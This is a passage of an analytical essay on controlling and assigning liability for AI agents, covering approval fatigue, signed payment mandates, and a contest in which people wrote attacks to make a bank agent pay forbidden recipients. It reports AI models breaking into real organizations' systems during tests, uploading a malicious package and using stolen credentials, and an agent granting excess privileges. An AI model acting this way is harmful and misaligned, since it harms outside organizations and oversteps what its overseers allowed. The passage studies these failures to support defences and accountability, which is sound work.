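The testers had nothing at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also published these results to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

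At these rates, human review of low-value actions costs far more than it saves. The agent described earlier makes 10,000 purchases of €20 a day, of which one in 1,000 goes wrong. Reviewing them takes about 42 hours, which costs €1,250 at €30 an hour. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of the bad purchases save about €27 a day, and those who catch 5% save €10.

People describe their own habits a little more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners who use AI agents. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

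Reading an approval request carefully doesn't always reveal whether the action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't contain enough information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

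People are more willing to object to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans over taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that they engage more when a request describes the whole job.

### Setting rules in advance

Standing rules are meant to replace many small decisions with a few careful ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the person had asked for.

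| How participants controlled the assistant | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model passed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| Set their own rules first | 10.9 | 40% |

Participants in the last group each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent still had to ask them about those actions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. They saw fewer requests than the group that had to approve every action, but once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules, the time saved was too small to be reliable.

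Unrequested actions can be welcome. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which most travellers would probably consider helpful. The study involved no real money, and Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Only the difference between the first and last rows remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. I'd therefore treat the study as weak evidence that rules make people worse at deciding, and better evidence that people avoid committing to broad rules.

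The categories partly explain why. A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride the person wanted, while permission to spend would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. Rules for particular payees and amounts would avoid this problem, but someone has to write them.

Experienced users often write rules that are far too broad. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which hardly limits the agent because it can write the program itself.

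### A purchase under a signed mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns narrower instructions into signed documents that software can check. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) reports that a new version of AP2 lets agents buy things while the customer is away. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops authentication standards, is using AP2 and a related Mastercard design, Verifiable Intent, as starting points for a common standard.

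The first version of AP2 had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces them with a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Each has an open form that contains the customer's limits and a closed form for one particular purchase. The process still runs from intent to cart to payment:

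1. Intent. A customer asks for running shoes for no more than €80. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that describes the shoes and an open payment mandate with the €80 limit. A trusted screen, which no language model may control, shows both to the customer, who signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
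2. Cart. The agent finds a pair for €60, and the shop signs a list of the goods and the price. The agent then signs a closed checkout mandate containing a hash of that list. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the shoes or the price.
3. Payment. The agent signs a closed payment mandate with the same hash and sends it, with the open one, to the firm that supplies the customer's payment details. That firm's software compares €60 with the €80 limit and releases a credential for this purchase. The agent gives the credential and the checkout mandates to the shop, which verifies that the basket is the one it signed and meets the customer's conditions. The shop then takes the payment.
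4. Receipts. The shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the customer approved and what each firm saw.

If the customer is present, they see the final basket and sign the closed mandates themselves. This resembles Europe's dynamic linking, which ties an authentication code to one amount and payee. A customer who will be away instead approves a range of possible purchases.

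If the agent misread a listing and tried to buy the €180 pair, the software in step 3 would refuse the purchase. The limit would prevent the mistake as well as provide evidence of it. AP2 requires ordinary fixed code to make this check, even if a firm uses a language model for the rest of the conversation.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists other limits a customer can set, including permitted merchants, permitted cards, a total budget and conditions for reusing the mandate. A total budget is harder to enforce than a price limit. Suppose an office manager gives a coffee-buying agent €200 a month, and the agent spends €150 at each of two shops. Each purchase is within the budget, so neither shop can tell from its own records that the agent has spent €300. The firms checking each purchase would need a shared record of earlier spending to enforce the budget.

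### EMVCo's shared record

On 1 September 2026, EMVCo, the company behind 3-D Secure, released for comment a draft framework for keeping such a record, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*.

EMVCo calls its proposed shared layer Intent Services. Firms could register the customer's instructions there, look them up before or after a payment, and update them as the agent spends money. In the coffee example, a firm could see that the agent had already spent €150 of its €200 and refuse the second purchase. Firms would still use signed mandates to prove who agreed to what, and would check the shared record to see how much the agent could still spend.

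EMVCo may later add standard ways to identify agents and to mark payments made by them, but its framework is still a technical consultation and nobody has to adopt it (PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*). A shared budget works only if every firm that accepts the agent's payments reports them.

### An experiment with fixed payment limits

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest test so far of a pre-action check, which automatically evaluates each proposed action before it happens. In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people wrote 4,371 attacks to try to make an AI agent at a simulated bank send money against the bank's rules. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 models from eight companies, with and without a check between the model and the payment tool.

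The check was deterministic, so the same payment request under the same rules always got the same answer. It didn't read the conversation or call another model. The main comparison covers Levels 2 to 4 of the contest, which allowed payments only to a short list of recipients and up to a maximum amount. Level 1 allowed any recipient and Level 5 allowed no payments, so neither is a useful test of a recipient limit.

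| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a forbidden transfer | 140 | 0 |

About one run in 550 sent money to a forbidden recipient without the check, and none did with it. The check refused only 187 of the 25,640 transfers that models requested, so it didn't get this result by blocking everything. In 68,970 matched pairs of runs with the same model and attack, the models asked to pay about equally often with and without the check, so it didn't make them more cautious. Those pairs included 105 forbidden transfers without the check and none with it.

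The true failure rate could still be above zero. The attacks came from 790 contest sessions, and attacks from the same session tend to resemble each other, so Uchibeke counts sessions instead of runs. If each session had more than about a 0.38% chance of producing a failure, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing none in 790. Without the check, 24 of the 790 sessions (3%) produced a forbidden transfer, and one session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers.

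The check compares the recipient with a list, and the experiment counts payments to recipients who aren't on that list. The count therefore has to be zero if the code works and the agent can't pay by another route. The experiment is useful because it confirms that the code worked against thousands of real attempts and shows how often the models failed without it. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfers even without the check, but a customer can't be sure that they would resist the next attack.

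Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and designed, ran and analysed the experiment. However, the outcome is a mechanical count, and Uchibeke has published the data and scoring code so that others can repeat it. The experiment used a simulated bank with one payment tool, and the contestants may differ from professional criminals. It also included no ordinary customers, so it doesn't show how many legitimate payments the check would refuse.

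The automated check is much faster than human review. In an earlier paper, Uchibeke put the check's typical delay at 53 milliseconds. At that rate, 10,000 checks take about nine minutes of computer time, whereas people would need 42 hours to review the same number of actions.

### What can still go wrong after a check

With the check in place, 25,370 runs ended in a successful payment, and all of them had begun with an attack. Most were at Level 4, where the rules told the agent to make documented transfers to one approved recipient, so many of the payments may have been proper. Uchibeke didn't try to judge whether they were, and the check established where the money went but not whether it was owed.

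The same problem arises without an attacker. An agent can mistakenly buy children's running shoes for €60 while staying within every limit the customer set. It can pay a genuine supplier twice for the same invoice, or order 40 bags of coffee for an office that needs two. A payee list prevents the £800 transfer to a stranger, but it doesn't show whether a supplier delivered anything.

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key signed a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent understood the request. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the customer wants before drafting the mandate. Suppose a customer asks for trail running shoes for no more than €80 including delivery, and the agent writes "running shoes, up to €80". If the customer glances at the screen and signs, road shoes at €80 plus delivery can pass every later check.

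A mandate therefore still depends on the customer reading it. Reading one document is much more realistic than reading 10,000 requests, but a mistake in it can affect every purchase made under the mandate. In Europe, recurring and merchant-initiated card payments, which also rely on standing permissions, already have higher fraud rates than the average remote payment.

How well approval works also depends on who writes the request the customer reads. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared requests written by the agent with requests that trusted software generated from the actual action. In the invoice example, a deceived agent might write "pay our regular supplier £800", while the software would show the new account number. Fifteen language models acted as approvers for both kinds of request. They caught 30% of the harmful actions when reading the agents'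 descriptions and 98% when reading the software's.

They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. The study had no human participants, so nobody has shown that people would improve as much. People can't spot a new account number if the screen doesn't show it. AP2's trusted screen should help with that problem, since a language model can't control it. But many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was in plain view.

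An accurate description of an action also isn't enough if the action can change after approval. Kodathala and colleagues found that such changes were possible in four of the eight agent systems where they could test for them.

Steps that are each valid can also combine to produce a wrong result. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built mathematical models of AP2 and three other protocols. They checked these with a program that either proves a security property for every possible sequence of events in the model or finds a sequence that breaks it. They reproduced 46 known problems or test cases and found 40 new inconsistencies, ten of them in AP2.

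One of the new findings is a flaw in a different protocol that can cause double charges without an attacker. When an agent pays for a service, the provider may record the spending but its reply may get lost. The agent reasonably tries again, and the provider records the same spending twice. Each message follows the rules, so checking messages one at a time doesn't reveal the error. The researchers' fix gives each request a permanent number, so that a repeat returns the first result instead of adding another charge.

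These findings concern particular versions of the written protocols, and a real shop or bank may have extra safeguards. The researchers tested the 13 new findings for the x402 protocol on three pieces of software and reproduced five on all three. The other eight affected only one, because the other two had additional checks or lacked the relevant feature. For each violation, the researchers designed a small change and proved that it removes the problem in their model. Fixed checks can therefore catch many such errors if they cover the whole transaction.

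### Limits for actions other than payments

Payments suit fixed limits because every payment has a recipient and an amount. Software can also restrict how often an agent pays and what it may pay for. These four kinds of limit (recipient, amount, rate and scope) carry over to some other actions:

| Action | What software can limit | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Sending emails | Recipients, messages per hour | Whether the text is true or reveals a secret |
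| Deleting files | Folders, number of files | Whether anyone still needs them |
| Renting cloud servers | Cost, number of machines | Whether the work is worth doing |
| Reading customer records | Which records, how many a day | What the agent does with the information |
| Changing access rights | The highest level it may grant | Whether that person should have access |
| Running a program | Files and networks it can reach | What it does within them |

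Recipient limits work well for sharing computer code because the danger depends largely on where the code goes. Companies routinely send code to their own private repositories, but posting it on a public website could be disastrous. Anthropic's automated reviewer now looks up whether the destination is public or private before it decides whether to allow the transfer. That part of the decision is a factual check, like looking up an account number.

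Scope limits can catch serious mistakes too. One of Anthropic's agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing information, tried to grant full administrative control. A rule capping the permissions it could grant would have stopped this without anyone needing to understand the agent's reasons. But people often give agents broader permissions than the task requires. One developer in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

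Rate limits are useful because a harmless action can become harmful when an agent repeats it. One email to a customer is rarely a problem, but 10,000 in an hour could damage a business. Each email would pass a check on its own, so the limit has to cover the agent's total activity, as brokers' limits on stock market orders often do.

Outside payments, it can be hard to tell which limit applies. A payment tool has a field for the amount, but other tools may have only a name and a description. Yan built a system in which a language model reads those descriptions and sorts tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting things. If a user bans a whole category, the ban's reliability depends on this sorting. In a simulation of such bans, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The test set contained many deliberately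 difficult tools, so error rates may be lower in ordinary use.

A command that runs a program is harder to check, because it can do almost anything depending on the program's code. Engineers usually put the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls which files and networks it can reach. This limits the possible damage without anyone having to predict what the program will do. It works less well if the agent needs valuable files for its job, since those have to be in the sandbox too.

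Some limits can make mistakes easier to repair instead of preventing them. An agent that may only move files to a recycling folder can still pick the wrong ones, but the owner has 30 days to notice. A ten-minute delay on outgoing emails gives people a chance to cancel them. Neither rule requires software that can identify important files or emails.

Legal advice, contract negotiations and medical decisions have no comparable list of approved answers. Software can enforce a few outer limits, such as a maximum dose for a prescription. But a dose below the maximum can still be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys, and a check against the maximum alone will approve it.

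## Making someone pay after an AI agent causes a loss

When an agent's harmful action passes every check, or nobody checked it, someone has to bear the loss. Charging the loss to a company compensates the victim and discourages the next accident only if four conditions hold:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. The victim, or a court, can trace it to its cause.
3. A responsible party can pay.
4. That party can change how the agent behaves.

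Card payments meet these conditions unusually well. If a thief buys €60 shoes with a stolen card, the charge appears on the cardholder's statement, and the network's records identify the shop and both banks. The firms have already accepted rules that allow a chargeback to reverse the payment without a court case and require the shop's bank to pay if the shop can't. The shop and the cardholder's bank can then add a check or refuse similar orders.

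Now suppose a clinic's agent emails one patient's medical file to another patient. The first patient may never find out. If the file turns up online a year later, it could have leaked from several places. The harm has no fixed dollar value, and nobody can reverse it.

### Victims who didn't know

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' task was to find hidden text by attacking a fictional target. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment, run with a partner called Irregular, had left them connected.

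Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

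These organizations had no part in the test and no contract setting out who would pay. The first two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest incidents then known dated from April. Anthropic also missed a fourth break-in, from January, in its first search and found it only in August. It reported in September that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The victims would probably never have traced the attacks without those transcripts, which they had no way to see.

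Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. But OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026).

Liability can even discourage a company from searching its logs for incidents, because the search may produce evidence against it. If the company expects to pay only for incidents that come to light, it saves money by not searching. Anthropic searched voluntarily after OpenAI's disclosure. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October the White House ordered frontier AI companies to disclose known "rogue AI" incidents immediately. The order makes it harder to hide an incident, but it doesn't cover incidents a company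 hasn't found.

Finding the right transcript also doesn't settle who was at fault. Anthropic's prompt didn't limit where the models could look for the hidden text. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked the internet connection, and either could have watched the tests more closely. Some victims had weak passwords or unprotected pages. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible, but that statement is not an admission of legal liability.

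The fourth condition was only partly met. In a simulated repeat of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic could therefore use training to improve the models' behaviour, but not to reliably prevent the attacks. It believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four incidents. The party that controls an agent's environment may be able to prevent harm more cheaply and reliably than the party that trains the model.

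### Choosing who pays

In ordinary use, up to four parties could bear the loss. Two of them are the deploying firm, which runs the agent for its own business or as a service for customers, and the tool provider, which supplies something the agent acts through, such as an email service.

| Who pays | What they can see | Whether they can pay | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their instructions and their own accounts | Often only small losses | Instructions, limits and whether to use an agent |
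| Deploying firm | Logs from all its agents | Varies widely | Permissions, checks and choice of model |
| Model developer | Activity on its own service, but not on copies that others run | Usually large losses, but not unlimited ones | Training and built-in safeguards |
| Tool provider | Requests to its own tool | Varies widely | What the tool accepts, and how often |

A user who bears the loss has a reason to set sensible limits on the agent, but can't fix a flaw in the model. The developer can fix the flaw for everyone, but may know nothing about the task. An email service can stop an agent after 100 messages in an hour, although it has no way to check whether the messages are true.

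Kahn warns that strict liability for developers could restrict open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Both effects are plausible, because a developer can't supervise copies of a model that anyone may download, and one that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to provide the customer's service itself.

When an AI agent harms outsiders, the deploying firm is usually the best party to make pay first. It chose the agent's permissions, and a victim is more likely to be able to identify the deploying firm than the company that trained the model. If the model was defective, the firm could then seek reimbursement from the developer. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic was both the developer and the deploying firm, so there was less scope to shift the loss to another company.

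Identifying the deploying firm can still be difficult. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they each control. Such duties would help a court find fault, but it would still need a way to divide the loss if two parties failed to meet theirs.

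### Current law in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if no one proves they were negligent. It covers stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). It applies only to products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

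Member states must put the directive into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Not all of them will be on time. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

Several of the directive's rules suit AI agents. A manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update. If a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, a court may accept proof that the defect or link was likely, according to EUbusiness. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

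But the directive compensates only natural persons. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If a defective agent turns off someone's heating and they fall ill, they may have a claim. The small firm that loses £800 to a doctored invoice has no claim under the directive, and neither does a security company whose systems an agent breaks into. A model still in internal testing may not count as "placed on the market" or "put into service".

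The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the law to cover testing and development, which would help victims of incidents like Anthropic's.

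For now, a European business that loses money to an agent depends mainly on its contracts and on national fault-based law.

### Current law in the United States

American victims rely mostly on state contract and tort law. But AI providers' contracts commonly exclude consequential damages (indirect losses such as missed sales), according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). If a coding agent deletes a shop's database, the shop might recover its subscription fee but not a week's lost orders.

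A stranger hasn't agreed to such a contract, so its exclusions don't bind them. But in most tort cases the victim must prove negligence, and many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Porcaro argues that courts should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, because nobody can fully remove its risk to digital infrastructure. The developer would then be liable even if it had been careful, as a tiger's owner is in Kahn's example.

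Companies are unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite a 2024 ruling in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday, an AI vendor, had acted as an employer's agent when screening job applicants. A California statute, AB 316, now bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Those companies can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

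California's attorney general sued OpenAI under other state laws on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state wants restitution for victims and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. It also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

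A state lawsuit helps when individual victims don't sue, but the penalties may be small. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement or affected person as a violation. The profits at stake are probably more important to OpenAI than the penalties.

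Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Insurance, collateral and capped funds

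A court judgment is worth little to a victim if the company that owes the money can't pay. Governments could require companies to insure their agents, as they require drivers to insure their cars. An insurer would then pay victims even if the company went bankrupt, and could charge less to companies that use better controls.

Compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on using AI agents if no insurer offered suitable cover. Xu and colleagues note that existing cyber and software policies mainly cover breaches, outages and professional errors, not the mistakes of an autonomous agent. Blycha and colleagues similarly think strict liability would discourage firms from using agents if the firms had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

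Firms could instead post collateral. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a €50,000 loss. If each firm sets aside €50,000, together they lock up €50 million to cover an average of €50,000 in losses a year. At a 5% cost of capital, that costs each firm €2,500 a year. Insurance would cost each firm €50 a year plus a share of the insurer's costs and profit margin. But collateral would cover every loss even if all 1,000 firms caused one at once.

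Some proposals would take the collateral from the agent itself. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) suggests that agents hold money in blockchain accounts and place payments in escrow until the work is done. Agents without assets could stake their reputation, which defaulting would damage. But a damaged reputation doesn't compensate anyone, and because the proposal also lets any agent create a new identity without permission, an agent that defaulted could start again under another identity.

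An agent might also keep running after its owner is gone, or have no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares this with maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship if its owner doesn't come forward. The paper suggests a court could seize an agent's operating funds in the same way. This would work only if the agent has funds and someone within the court's jurisdiction controls access to them.

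Roman law offers a model for limiting what an owner owes. A slaveholder could let an enslaved person trade with a separate fund, the *peculium*. Trading partners could sue the slaveholder, but usually for no more than the fund was worth. The limit didn't apply to deals the slaveholder had ordered. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a digital *peculium* for robots and software agents.

A capped fund is reasonable for suppliers, who can check its size before they deal with the agent, but much worse for strangers, who never chose to take the risk. The cap also recreates the judgment-proof problem by design, because an owner who can lose only a €5,000 fund has too little reason to prevent a €50,000 loss.

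### Pricing risk from an agent's logs

Insurers have little claims history for AI agents, and the same model can be harmless in one company and ruinous in another. Xu and colleagues therefore propose trace-economic underwriting, which sets insurance prices using traces, the logs of what an agent did. Their unit of insurance is one task performed for one customer, together with its trace.

Software first sorts each action in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. Fixed rules then score the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data adds nothing to the risk. The rules combine these scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the average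 claim:

*p* × *v* × (1 − *k*) × average of min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)

Here *p* is the chance of a loss, *v* reflects how well the logs tie the loss to the agent, and *k* is the share the customer bears. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the most the insurer will pay. Suppose an agent's task has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a €50,000 loss, with a deductible of €5,000, a limit of €30,000, *k* of 10% and *v* of 80%. The insurer would pay €27,000 on a valid claim, or an average of €21.60 per task.

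The premium is the average claim plus a margin, plus a share of the average claim in the worst 5% of cases. In this example, the worst-case average is €432, the margin is 20% and the share is 30%. The premium is therefore about €156, or seven times the average claim, and most of it pays for the insurer's exposure to rare, large losses.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, a flat price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on traces differed by $569. Flat pricing also overcharged low-risk customers, and as they left, the remaining pool became riskier and the price rose.

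The $569 figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers' own rules generated the losses that the method then priced. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels that the rules produced, but this doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right. In a more informative test on 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of data did so 68% of the time.

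Traces also helped to decide which tasks to check before the agent did something irreversible. On the 1,000 real traces, checking the 19% of tasks selected this way reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same result but had to review 51% of the tasks. These losses are also estimates from the researchers' rules. Accurate prices alone didn't reduce the worst losses, though the comparison apparently didn't let customers respond to a high premium by taking more care.

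Even accurate prices didn't keep the insurer solvent. Premiums covered claims and administrative costs 4.5% of the time without a charge for worst-case losses, and 79.8% of the time with the highest charge tested. With that charge, insurance was worthwhile for only about half of the simulated tasks, or two-thirds if the insurer could also require checks. The method is unsuitable for general-purpose agents because an insurer needs comparable records from agents with a defined job and limited permissions.

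### Unforeseen harms and shared failures

Liability doesn't require anyone to list forbidden acts in advance. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its intended limits. Mythos 5 uploaded its package because a document in the exercise mentioned software that didn't exist, a situation a regulator would have been unlikely to write a rule about. A company that has to pay for the losses its agents cause has a reason to study its logs and failed tests, which a regulator may never see, and can choose the cheapest fix.

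A simple rule can also prevent harms that nobody foresees. Confirming before each test that the machines were offline would have prevented all four break-ins, whatever the models tried.

A failure that affects many customers at once is a harder problem for liability. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms whose agents all use the same model. In a normal year, claims average €500 per firm. In one year out of 100, a shared flaw costs every firm €100,000. Averaged over all years, claims are about €1,500 per firm per year, so the insurer might collect €1.5 million a year in premiums, but it would owe €100 million in the bad year.

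Adding more customers doesn't help. With 10,000 firms, the insurer collects €15 million and owes €1 billion. Xu and colleagues express this mathematically. If *q* is the chance of a shared failure, the variance of the average claim approaches

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (average claim in a shared failure − average claim otherwise)²

as the number of customers grows. If the firms' losses were independent, it would approach zero.

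Insurers can respond with payout limits, exclusions or reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Limits and exclusions leave the operator to bear the largest losses, and victims bear whatever it can't pay. Xu and colleagues also suggest a public backstop, with the government covering losses too large for private insurers. Victims would get paid, but operators would have less reason to prevent a disaster unless the government charged them for the coverage.

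For harms that money can't undo, such as the clinic's leaked file, liability helps only if the prospect of paying makes the operator more careful beforehand.

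## Rules that combine prior checks with liability

If a stockbroker's software buys the wrong shares, the broker normally has to pay for them, so it already has a strong reason to be careful. American and European regulators still require brokers to check orders before sending them to the market. Europe's transaction risk analysis exemption, the card networks' liability shifts, America's Article 4A and several recent payment rules also combine prior checks with liability.

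The rules in this table differ most in who pays when a payment or trade passes the check and still causes a loss:

| Rule | What firms check first | Who pays if a firm skips the check | Who pays if the check doesn't prevent the loss | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading (US and EU) | Size, price and total value of orders | The firm that traded, plus any fine | The firm that traded | Mostly individual failures |
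| Scam refunds (UK) | Whatever each bank chooses | The two banks, half each | The two banks, half each | Losses fell at first, but the cause is uncertain |
| Payment Services Regulation (EU, not yet law) | The payee's name and signs of fraud | The payment provider | Usually the customer, but the bank if the fraudster posed as the bank | None yet |
| Phishing losses (Singapore) | A list of duties for banks and phone companies | The firm that failed, starting with the bank | The customer | Hard to separate from other measures |
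| Authentication directions (India) | Two factors | The issuer | Depends on separate rules | Too recent to judge |

### Limits on orders before they reach the market

Automated trading is the closest regulated equivalent to a fast AI agent, because a trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone looks at the first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them.

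The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires two kinds of financial limit. The first applies to the total, so if a customer has used $4.9 million of a $5 million limit, the broker's software must reject another order for $200,000, even if nothing else is wrong with it. The second is meant to catch mistakes, such as an absurd price or size, or an apparent duplicate. The broker must check for these in single orders and in groups sent over a short period.

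*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) also requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker can't rely on a customer's promise that the customer's software is safe. The equivalent for AI agents would be a limit that the bank enforces regardless of what the agent's seller says.

Each year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

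### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error led it to buy and sell billions of dollars of shares it had not meant to trade. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

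One of Knight's programs split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had relied on a counter to stop sending orders when the customer had all the shares they wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old code still worked.

In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that used to switch on the old code. When customer orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old code. Without the counter, it kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

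Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or over $10 million per minute of the error.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when trading began, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms and updated late when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too.

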